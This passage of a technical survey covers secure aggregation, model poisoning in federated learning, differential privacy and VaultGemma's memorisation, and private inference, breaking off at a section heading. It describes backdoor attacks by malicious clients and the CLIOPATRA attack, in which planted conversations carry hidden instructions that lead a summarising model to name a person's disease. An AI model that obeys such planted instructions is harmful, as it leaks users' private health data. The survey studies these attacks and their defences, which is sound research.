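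### Clients that drop out

If lender 3 loses its connection before sending −7, the server has only 5 and 8, which add up to 13. The other two lenders' unmasked updates add up to 7. The extra 6 comes from the masks −4 and 10, which lender 3's value would have cancelled.

Phones often lose their connections, so each client splits its secret key among the others in advance with Shamir's secret sharing. To split the number 9, for example, it picks a random slope, say 40, and computes 9 + 40x modulo 101 at x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives the shares 49, 89 and 28. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the 9, while a single share is compatible with every possible secret. A curve of higher degree raises the threshold, which is the number of shares needed to recover the secret.

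The server can now ask lenders 1 and 2 for their shares of lender 3's key, recompute the missing masks and subtract them. But if lender 3's message, −7, was only late and arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can remove them and read the update, −1. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask, made from a private seed that it also splits into shares. The other clients release shares of its key if it has dropped out, or of its private seed if it hasn't, but never both.

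The full protocol has five steps.

1. Each client publishes its public keys.
2. Each client splits its secret key and private seed into shares, encrypts them for the other clients and sends them through the server.
3. Each client sends its update with all its masks added.
4. The clients sign the server's list of those still present. Without this step, a malicious server could tell some clients that lender 3 had left and others that it had stayed, and so collect both kinds of share.
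5. The remaining clients send the shares the server needs, and it removes the leftover masks from the sum.

Step 4 is unnecessary if the server is semi-honest. Against a malicious server, clients also need a trustworthy directory of public keys. Without one, the server could invent all of a client's partners and collect every share itself.

Secure aggregation increases traffic modestly, but dropouts can greatly increase the server's computation. For 1,024 users and about a million weights, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as without protection. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 weights, their server needed 4.9 seconds of computation when everyone stayed, 181 seconds when 10 per cent left and 414 seconds when 30 per cent left. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding pairwise masks as a major bottleneck. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic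 Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme whose traffic for recovering from dropouts adapts to the number of clients that actually leave.

### An update of 100

Suppose lender 3 submits 100 instead of −1. With the small masks, it sends 94 instead of −7, and the sum becomes 107. With the masks modulo 1,000, it sends 971 instead of 870, and 971 looks no more suspicious than 870. The average change is now about 36 hundredths, which raises the weight on income to 3.36. The applicant with x = (4, 2), who scored 9 under the original formula and was refused, now scores 10.4 and gets the loan. A trusted party adding up the same inputs would also have returned 107, so the protocol is still secure by the simulator definition.

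If the server could see 2, 5 and 100, it could use the median, 5, instead of the average. The median of the honest updates would have been 2, so lender 3 can shift it only slightly. But the server cannot work out the median from the sum, because 35, 36 and 36 also add up to 107 and their median is 36. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one malicious client. A client with any nonzero coefficient can choose an update that brings the total to any value it likes.

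The server could in principle compute a median under MPC. MPC handles sums well because parties can add their shares without communicating. Multiplication is harder because if two servers hold a and b as a1 + a2 and b1 + b2, the product contains the term a1·b2, and neither server has both factors. They have to exchange messages for each multiplication, and each comparison needed for the median takes many multiplications. They also can't skip steps when an answer becomes clear early, because the timing would reveal something about the data.

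### Measured attacks

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) measured how much one malicious client can do. The experiments used one model that read handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, and another that classified photographs, with 40. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor that would make the first model read a 7 as a 1 and the second label green cars as birds. One client succeeded in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, which let it outweigh all the honest clients. The experiments tested the averaging rule rather than the cryptography, but secure aggregation returns the same average.

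Some attackers only want to ruin the model. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), one attacker among 11 honest clients sent random noise, which completely disrupted training by plain averaging. With the paper's defence, accuracy stayed near the level reached without an attack, about 80 per cent. The defence gives clients reputations and recovers after a bad round without inspecting individual updates, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. This kind of attack is easier to handle than a backdoor because the server can detect the drop in accuracy, whereas a model with a backdoor performs normally on ordinary tests.

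### Proofs that a hidden update is small

In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues left checking inputs to future work, because even one proof that an input was in range would have required more resources than their entire protocol. Later systems made such proofs practical. The client sends a commitment, which is a short value that fixes its update without revealing it, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the update lies within agreed bounds. If the bound is 10, lender 3 can't produce a valid proof for 100.

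Prio (2017) splits each client's data between two or more servers, which check a proof on their shares. At least one server must not collude with the others. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) adapted Prio's proofs to a single server by having the clients check one another. It can enforce any fixed test of an individual update and tolerates malicious clients if they make up less than about a third of the group. With 100 clients, a tenth of them sending poisoned updates, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds. However, each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients.

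RoFL works with a single server and limits either the largest entry in an update or the update's overall length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When it limits length, it also limits every entry, because the arithmetic is modular and a large entry could otherwise pass as a small one. Modulo 101, for instance, 45² = 2,025 is 5, so an entry of 45 would seem barely larger than 2.

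To save time, the server can check a random selection of entries, chosen only after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5 per cent of a large update's entries are over the limit, a check of about 3,700 entries has roughly a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. An attack that alters only a few weights could still go undetected. Lycklama and colleagues timed each round with 48 clients. For the two largest models, they extrapolated the time needed to check every entry.

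| Model | Weights | Secure aggregation only | Every entry checked | Random entries checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| Small photo classifier | 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| Larger photo classifier | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s | 131 s |
| Text generator | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s | 1,114 s |

Random checks don't reduce the traffic, which remains about 25 times that of secure aggregation alone.

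*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) replaces the pairwise masks with lattice encryption. In the Bel-0 example, a ciphertext had the form b = ka + 20m + e, with the key k, the message m and the noise e. If all clients use the same random a, adding their ciphertexts also adds their keys, so the server can decrypt the total with the sum of the keys, without needing any individual key. Each key is only 256 numbers long, however large the model is. Clients split their keys among a committee of about 500 clients, whose members add up the shares they hold and return only the totals. Each client also proves that its ciphertext, shares and update size are valid. Proving this takes about one second for an update with 1,000 weights and 15 seconds for one with 16,000. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and treat large language models as out of scope.

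Armadillo's confidentiality proof assumes a semi-honest server. RoFL claims to protect clients from a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues object that this has not been proved. The usual proof for secure aggregation lets the simulator change certain random values afterwards, but commitments are designed to prevent such changes. Their objection doesn't show how a malicious server could attack RoFL, and they acknowledge that a different proof may be possible.

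### Harmful updates of ordinary size

A bound of 10 slows the attack but doesn't stop it, because lender 3 can still send 10 in every round with a valid proof. If the other two lenders send 0, the weight on income rises by 3.3 hundredths each round. After eight rounds it is about 3.27, and the applicant with x = (4, 2) gets the loan.

In practice, the other clients' updates would counteract the change if their own records contradicted it. Lycklama and colleagues found that this makes a large difference. They set the bound at 1.5 times the median size of the clients' updates and let one attacker take part in every round. A backdoor for common images, such as ordinary sevens, never worked more than 10 per cent of the time. But after 75 rounds the digit model misread sevens written in the European style half the time, and after 500 rounds the photo model mistook Southwest Airlines planes for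 trucks half the time. Few honest clients had these rare images, so few of their updates corrected the error. Adding an artificial trigger to common images had a similar effect.

The attacker does not need to cheat in the protocol. In some tests, running the training program correctly on mislabelled pictures was nearly as effective against rare images as cheating, so a proof that the client had run the program correctly would not have helped.

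Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistence unlikely in practice, because a server picks phones at random and an attacker would need to control more than 1 per cent of them to be chosen regularly. That assumption is reasonable for a keyboard with hundreds of millions of users, but not for three lenders who all take part in every round.

A server that can see individual updates is still not fully protected against poisoning. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that use statistics about honest updates to keep each entry of a malicious update within a plausible range, or that limit the distance between the malicious update and the honest ones. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt in this way can defeat robust averaging rules even without knowing which rule the server uses.

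### Robustness, privacy and efficiency together

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Can Machines Learn Robustly, Privately, and Efficiently?*, argue that distributed learning can achieve any two of robustness, privacy and efficiency fairly well, but that nobody has combined all three against the strongest attackers. Averaging is easy to encrypt but less robust than the median. Computing the median takes a fraction of a millisecond on plain data, but it took more than two minutes under homomorphic encryption for a model with 713,000 weights and nine participants. Encrypted averaging took 1.1 seconds for a larger model in another team's system.

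They have a proof for one version of the claim, in which clients hide their updates by adding noise that satisfies differential privacy. For a standard class of training problems, robustness then adds an error proportional to

(f/n) · 1/(ε²m²)

where f of the n clients are malicious, each client has m records, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If the malicious share f/n stays the same, recruiting more clients doesn't reduce this error. Their case against encryption rests on measured costs, which later work can reduce.

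| System | Who cannot see single updates | Protection against bad updates | Main cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | Server and other clients | None | About twice the plain traffic |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (EIFFeL) | Server and other clients | Any fixed test of one update | Work per client grows with the square of the group |
| Lycklama and colleagues (RoFL) | Server and other clients | Limit on size | 5 to 37 times the traffic of secure aggregation |
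| Ma and colleagues (Armadillo) | Semi-honest server and other clients | Limit on size | Tested only up to about 16,000 weights |
| Encrypted median, reported by Allouah and colleagues | Server | Comparison of all updates | Over two minutes per round with nine clients |

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the server see every update. The server excludes updates that point in a very different direction from the sum of all updates, and publishes a proof that it applied this rule correctly. The proof hides individual updates from everyone else. Average accuracy loss under attack stayed below 4 per cent, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. The paper leaves out secrecy from the server because handling all three threats at once was too much for one article.

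The claim is true in a weaker form. Testing each hidden update separately is now practical for small models, but comparing hidden updates with one another is still slow. At two minutes a round, 300 rounds of encrypted medians take ten hours, which would be too slow for a phone keyboard but might suit nine hospitals that train a model once a year. It also helps to have two servers that don't collude and some trusted data. Allouah and colleagues cite a system with both that trained a model of 270,000 weights with 100 participants in about 100 seconds. It lost at most 3 per cent accuracy when a fifth of the participants were malicious.

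### When clients cheat or leave

Raising the threshold in secret sharing improves confidentiality but reduces availability. With 100 clients and a threshold of 67, the server gets no sum if 34 clients leave. With a threshold of 34, the server gets a sum unless 67 clients leave, but a server colluding with 34 clients could unmask anyone else's update. Whatever the threshold, a group of 50 clients can either block the sum or help the server spy on the others.

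The general limit mentioned earlier, that no protocol can guarantee fair completion without an honest majority, comes from Richard Cleve's 1986 study of two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages. Each party needs a fallback answer in case the other quits. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message, so they agree half the time, but they must always agree after the last one. Some message in between must therefore make them noticeably more likely to agree, and a party can bias the coin by quitting at that point whenever the result looks unfavourable. With r rounds, the bias is at least proportional to 1/r. The argument extends to larger groups.

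Federated learning partly avoids this problem because only the server receives the sum, and its operator normally wants the protocol to finish. But in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, one malicious client can still stop the round by sending malformed messages that make enough others abort. RoFL can detect that the masks don't cancel, but the server then has to abandon the round and try other clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this to prevent training, so their protocol, EIFFeL, removes bad updates and continues. Ma and colleagues' comparison table lists EIFFeL as robust, although their text groups it with protocols that may abort. According to EIFFeL's own proof, a client with a malformed update can't force an abort, but a server that wrongly excludes an honest client can trigger one.

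To handle ordinary dropouts, a server waits for a fixed time, treats late clients as gone, and continues if enough remain. This favours protocols with few rounds, because if 1 per cent of clients miss each deadline, a 20-round protocol can lose 20 per cent of them. ACORN-robust, an earlier system that also removes cheaters, needs 9 to 13 rounds, while Armadillo needs three. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust at least 203 to 341, mostly spent waiting. The ACORN-robust times are partly estimates because its designers never implemented it.

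Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is a prominent example of secure aggregation in use, and A-SIT, an Austrian information security centre, features it in its report on these protocols. Flower, which makes software for federated learning, offers a secure aggregation module in which each client interacts only once per aggregation. Harish Karthikeyan of JPMorgan, one of Armadillo's designers, contributed the module. Other organisations can use it, but its availability doesn't show how many do. Systems with several independent servers, like Prio, have been harder to introduce. Lycklama and colleagues heard from people in the industry that organisations struggled to set them up even with an outside non-profit as one of the operators.

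EIFFeL, RoFL and Armadillo are research prototypes. Without checks like theirs, a server can discard an obviously malformed sum and rerun the round, as Bonawitz and colleagues suggest. But they concede that a client that merely doubles its real values would be hard to detect.

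## Differential privacy and what a trained model reveals about its data

Suppose the three lenders train their model entirely under encryption, so that nobody sees a borrower's record, an update or any intermediate value. Then they publish the finished weights.

The weights can still reveal a record. Suppose the constant in the formula, 1, is the average of one number computed from each of 100 past borrowers, so the numbers add up to 100. Someone who knows that 99 of them add up to 97 can work out that the last borrower's number is 3. The encryption worked as intended, because the lenders meant to publish that average. This is a failure of output privacy, which De Cristofaro separates from confidentiality for this reason.

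### Traces of the training data

Membership inference is an attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a cancer clinic trained the model on its patients' records, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because training adjusts the weights to fit the training records, so a model tends to give them a higher probability than similar records outside the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method, in which the attacker trains many imitation models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

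Large language models are harder targets, since they are trained on each text only a few times among billions of others. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion weights. The attack beat guessing, but its score stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, meaning that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, it would pick the training text less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

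An average like that can hide a few badly exposed records. A model can reproduce some of its training texts, which researchers call memorisation. The usual test, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and check whether it produces the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran this test on 14,460 passages occurring at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7 per cent of them exactly, and the larger Gemma 7B completed 13.6 per cent.

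These rates probably include some false positives, because models can also produce real text they never trained on if it is predictable enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes measuring how often this happens with comparable text from outside the training data, using the result to set a threshold, and counting only completions that exceed it. Long passages are stronger evidence of memorisation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered near-verbatim book text from commercial models whose training data is secret, and argues that memorisation is the only plausible explanation for matches that long and accurate.

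### The definition

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can influence what comes out. A randomised procedure M, such as a training program, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs. S might be "all models whose weight on income is above 3.1". The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the two datasets would give exactly the same distribution of models. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the first limit fails. The datasets can also swap places, so including a record can make no outcome much likelier or much less likely.

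When δ is zero, the formula means that seeing the model can multiply an observer's odds that a particular record was in the data by at most e^ε. If the observer starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, then at ε = 2 the odds can rise to at most about 7.39 to 1. That is a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 88 per cent.

| ε | Odds grow at most by a factor of | Starting from 50%, at most | Starting from 1%, at most |
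|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The limit holds whatever else the observer knows, including all the other records, and however much computing power they have. Real attacks usually reveal much less than the limit allows.

In the secrecy game for encryption, the attacker's advantage has to be negligible. A useful model can't meet that standard. If one record changes the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, then k records change them by at most e^(kε), so with a negligible ε even the whole dataset would barely affect the model. Repeated records get weaker protection for the same reason. With five copies of a text at ε = 2, the combined bound is ε = 10, which allows an observer's confidence that the text was in the data to rise from 50 per cent to as much as 99.995 per cent.

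Differential privacy also doesn't hide general patterns. If the model shows that people with large debts often default, that finding may harm an indebted applicant whether or not their own record was in the data.

### Training with clipping and noise

Ordinary training works in small steps. At each step, the program computes a gradient for every record in a batch, which is a list of how much each weight should change to fit that record better. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD, the private version, changes this procedure in four places.

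1. The program picks each batch at random, so nobody outside knows which steps used a given record.
2. It clips each record's gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. Then it divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
4. An accounting program keeps track of the privacy loss over all the steps.

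Suppose the gradients of four borrowers for the weight on income are 2, −1, 3 and 40. They add up to 44, mostly because of the last borrower. If the program limits each gradient to a size of 4, the gradients become 2, −1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8. Without the last borrower the sum would be 4, so the noise has to hide a difference of 4 instead of 40. If the noise is −1.5, the program uses 6.5.

The simplest accounting method adds up the ε of every step. That would be very wasteful for a long run, since a total ε of 2 spread over 100,000 steps would leave 0.00002 for each. Better methods use the facts that most steps don't touch a given record and that the noise in different steps is independent.

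Once training ends, nothing anyone does with the weights can weaken the differential privacy guarantee, so it holds even against attackers who have the whole model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that this is more protection than many services need, because their users see only the model's answers. It is the right level of protection for a model that anyone can download.

### VaultGemma

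In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it trained with differential privacy from the first step. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, where the protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The noise did much less damage than in the example with four borrowers because it was spread over VaultGemma's batches, which averaged 517,989 sequences. With the same limit of 4 and VaultGemma's noise setting, the typical noise in the average would be about 0.6 for four records and less than five millionths for a VaultGemma batch. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, therefore advise developers who use DP to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without it.

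The guarantee is weaker than the small value of δ suggests. The 13 trillion tokens of training data make nearly 13 billion sequences. A badly designed procedure could publish each sequence in full with a probability of 1.1 × 10^−10, or one or two sequences on average, and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. DP-SGD doesn't fail in this way, because its protection weakens gradually as the random noise becomes less favorable, but the values of ε and δ alone don't rule out such a failure.

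What counts as a record matters more, because a long document fills several sequences and a person may appear in thousands of documents. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain. They add that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers can tell which data came from which user.

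Google tested memorisation on about a million training samples, again prompting each model with 50 tokens and checking the next 50. It found none in VaultGemma, even when it counted completions that differed from the original by up to 10 per cent. Every ordinary Gemma model showed some. Diwan and colleagues object that a random sample consists mostly of texts that occur once, which models rarely memorise anyway. On their repeated passages, VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent exactly, against 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with a similar recipe. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent.

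This is consistent with the guarantee, which is very weak for a text with five or more copies. Some of the completions may also be good guesses, and VaultGemma's advantage may come partly from being a weaker model in general. But in one case it completed the second half of a 40-character SHA-1 hash, and 20 random-looking characters are too many to guess by luck. The researchers also asked for contact details of people with common first names, and two of 200 answers matched real people. They can't tell whether those details were in the training data.

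### The loss of quality

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

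Google says private training now produces models about as good as non-private models from five years earlier. That slightly overstates the private model's performance on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 is well ahead. But differential privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between the private model and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 had a newer training recipe.

The largest loss is in general knowledge, as one would expect from a method that suppresses rare facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a model trained this way makes up false facts rather than leaving the rare ones out. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles, asked it to write articles on the same topics, and measured the share of its claims that the originals supported. For articles about recent AI products,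 the share was 37.7 per cent without DP, 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8. It was 32.9 before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain.

The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these articles. But human raters saw the same trend, and a plausible explanation is that the noise flattens the model's probabilities, which makes wrong words more likely. The result is discouraging because ε = 8 is already a weak guarantee, as the table above shows.

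VaultGemma still seems to be the largest open language model pretrained from scratch with DP. Later work has mostly applied DP to fine-tuning, as in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), which adapts an existing code-completion model to private code. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, but as Google warns in its report, DP then protects only the fine-tuning data, and whatever the model memorised during pretraining stays in it.

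### Private details in published summaries

Models also process sensitive data after training, and companies publish statistics about that data. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. One model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and drops groups that are too small. A second model summarises each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for private information. *Clio* (2024) reports that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the results.

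None of these steps comes with a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an outsider could exploit them. The attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that mention those details. If the tool groups the victim's conversation with them, the group reaches 50 and the tool publishes a summary. Otherwise, it drops the group. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to name the disease.

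The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on 100 invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. When Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the summaries, the attack extracted the disease in up to 65 per cent of cases with nearly perfect precision. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the prompts, the cautious version of the attack gave an answer in 17 per cent of cases and was always right. If the attacker also guessed in the remaining cases, the success rate was 34 to 39 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for guessing without any summaries. The privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them its best rating.

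Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but questioned whether the attack was feasible. It explained why in August 2026, when it published summaries from three outside studies of about 250,000 conversations each. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), an attacker would have to plant conversations before knowing a study's question or dates, and those conversations would then have to get through random sampling and human review. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks with the summaries and could not identify anyone.

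Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that attackers already send Claude millions of messages through fake accounts. They are right that the audit doesn't settle the matter, because the Imperial team received finished summaries and couldn't test an attack that has to start before the data is collected.

Random sampling is a better defence than this exchange suggests. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, the attacker can plant 49,000 conversations to get about 49 into the sample, but the victim's conversation still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Large samples also help. With 100,000 other conversations, the attack on the Claude version worked for 2 per cent of victims, even when the attacker knew five symptoms. An attack on a chosen person therefore looks impractical at present, but this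 judgement depends on the effort required, which could change.

DP would replace that judgement with a limit that holds whatever the attacker plants. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on URANIA, a similar system with DP, and the attack's precision against the Claude version fell from 100 to 48 per cent at ε = 25. A budget that large formally guarantees almost no protection, so the noise protected users more than the guarantee required. However, URANIA's summaries are noticeably less useful.

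*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) introduced a Google system in which a language model sorts transcripts into categories inside protected hardware. The system releases only noisy counts, without any free-text summaries. Slides from a 2026 USENIX talk give a budget of ε = 1 per user for finding the categories and describe the design as "Any prompt in, DP histogram out". Hidden instructions might make the model put a conversation in the wrong category, but each user can still change the counts only slightly.

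### Why DP does not replace encryption

VaultGemma's guarantee protects people from those who use the model, but not from Google, which had all the training text in readable form. VaultGemma uses the central form of DP, in which a trusted party collects the data and adds the noise.

DP training also doesn't protect the prompts that people later send to the model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small after private fine-tuning with privacy budgets of 2, 4 and 8. An attacker could pick out every one of the 1,500 test prompts from the numbers inside the model's sixth layer, at every budget. Someone who wants to hide a prompt from the server needs a tool like FHE or a TEE.

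Clients who don't trust the collector could each add noise to their contributions before sending them. But each contribution would then need enough noise to hide it on its own, and the noise would add up when the contributions are summed. With 1,000 clients, the total would be about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) as noisy as if a trusted party had added noise once.

Secure aggregation avoids most of this loss. Each client adds a small share of the noise to its update and then applies the masks, so the server sees only the noisy sum. In the earlier example, the lenders' updates were 2, 5 and −1. If they add noise of 1, −2 and 3, their noisy updates are 3, 3 and 2, and the server learns the sum 8 instead of the true sum 6. One lender's share of noise would hide little on its own, but the masks hide the individual values, and the sum contains all three shares.

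The masks and the noise protect against different attacks. Without noise, the server could compare a round in which the sum was 6 with one in which lender 3 was absent and the sum was 7, and infer that lender 3's update was −1. Without masks, it could read each of the three updates with only a little noise added. The masks work only with whole numbers, so the noise must consist of whole numbers too. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) proves that when many clients each add a share of such noise, the total has almost exactly the intended distribution. The protection depends on the clients actually adding their shares. If a third of them drop out or collude with the server, a third of the noise variance no longer protects the others.

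Google used this combination to train models for its Gboard keyboard, and has now replaced it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which phones upload encrypted training data and protected hardware trains the models with central DP. Each phone first checks a public log of the programs that may process its data, so outsiders can inspect how those programs add noise. They could not verify what the server did in the old system.

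The new system also needs less noise for the same guarantee because the server can use everyone's data equally often and space out the uses as far as possible. Previously, phones took part whenever they were available. Google says the resulting models are more accurate and have smaller privacy budgets. After a crash, a restarted program could publish the same training round again with fresh noise, and anyone who averaged the two versions would remove some of the noise. The system therefore lets a program resume only from a point after its last published result.

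The new system's drawback is that it depends more on hardware. Someone who breaks its protected hardware may be able to read what people typed, whereas someone who broke the old server's security would find masked updates and noisy sums. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known weaknesses. Their system makes uploads undecryptable after a set time, but only on a best-effort basis.

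Google has found a way to keep both protections for simple statistics. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a form of secure aggregation that runs inside a TEE and requires a single message from each phone. Small committees of phones help decrypt the total, which already includes DP noise. Even an attacker who defeats the hardware cannot read any individual phone's data. The method so far handles only sums, which is enough to measure how often a safety feature on Android phones works but not to train a model inside the server, which requires much more than addition.

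## Adversarial inputs and jailbreak prompts sent under encryption

Private inference hides a client's input from the server, whatever the client intends. A client can craft an input to get an undeserved loan, a false match from a face recognition system or a forbidden answer from a chatbot, and then encrypt it. Resisting such inputs depends on the model's robustness, which encryption doesn't improve. Encryption also rules out many of the provider's usual defences, because they require inspecting the input.

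### The same mistake under encryption

An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 scores 9 − 2 + 1 = 8, and the lender refuses the loan. If the applicant changes the income to 3.4 and the debt to 0.6, the score is 10.2 − 1.2 + 1 = 10, and the lender approves it.

The toy FHE scheme from the Bel-0 section gives the same result. With the same key and random numbers as before, the applicant's device encrypts 3.4 as (123, 930) and 0.6 as (45, 326). The server applies its formula and returns (279, 158). The device computes 158 − 7·279 = −1795, which is 205 modulo 1000. It then divides by 20 to get 10.25 and rounds to 10.

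This has to happen, because correct FHE returns f(x), apart from a small error, even for inputs chosen because f gets them wrong. The error could change the decision for an input exactly on the threshold, but it is as likely to cause an approval as a rejection. A protocol secure against malicious clients, such as Muse, doesn't help either, because this applicant follows the protocol exactly and a trusted party would also have returned 10.

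With only two features, an attacker can't change the score much, since a shift of t in each raises it by at most 3t + 2t = 5t. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. In a linear model with 3,072 weights of size 0.1, changing every feature by only 0.01 can move the score by about 3. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) shows a picture that a network labels "tabby cat" with 48 per cent confidence. After a little noise is added, the network labels it "mosquito net" with 99.99 per cent confidence.

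### Attacks on private image classifiers

*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, February 2026) reports attacks of this kind on image classifiers that run under FHE. The attacking client sends an encrypted image, decrypts the score for each class, and uses the scores to guide small changes to the image until the network misclassifies it. The paper reports that this takes 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier methods that rely only on a model's answers.

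They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and on retina photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. They compared it with two earlier attacks, Square and SimBA-DCT. A targeted attack had to produce one particular wrong class within 300 queries, and an untargeted attack had to produce any wrong class within 100. They also tested their defence on handwritten digits.

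On CIFAR-10, the new attack succeeded in 94 per cent of targeted attempts, compared with 72 per cent for Square and 74 per cent for SimBA-DCT. It used 202 queries on average, while the older attacks used about 302, or 1.5 times as many. For untargeted attacks, all three averaged about 100 queries. The older attacks' averages are at the query caps, so they may understate the difference, but the factor of 3 to 8 doesn't follow from them.

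The defence adds random noise to the scores, which the server can do without seeing the image. The client judges each change by comparing the scores before and after it, and the noise sometimes reverses that comparison. If a change really moved the score by A, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the comparison misleads the client with probability

1/2 − 1/2 · erf(A / 2σ)

where erf is the error function from statistics. With σ = 0.1, as in the experiments, a change of 0.05 seems to go in the wrong direction 36 per cent of the time. An honest client is much less affected, because it only needs to know which class has the highest score. If that class leads the next by 0.5, the noise swaps them about once in 5,000 queries.

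The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Targeted attacks that failed | Untargeted attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 72.9% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Noise on the input and in training | 73.7% | 56.3% | 10.4% |
| Training on adversarial images | 67.9% | 86.2% | 49.1% |
| RobPI: noise on the output | 74.1% | 88.0% | 56.2% |
| RobPI: noise on the output and in training | 74.6% | 91.9% | 63.4% |

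Xue and colleagues report a reduction of about 92 per cent in their abstract, which is the best of these results. On the retina photographs, 88.7 per cent of targeted attacks and 66.4 per cent of untargeted attacks failed, so more than a third of untargeted attacks still succeeded.

The noise makes an adversarial input harder to find, but the model still gets that input wrong. An applicant who already knows the lending formula doesn't need to search for one. The figures (3.5, 0.5) score 10.5, and noise of about 0.1 won't turn that score into a refusal.

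### Encryption or the network

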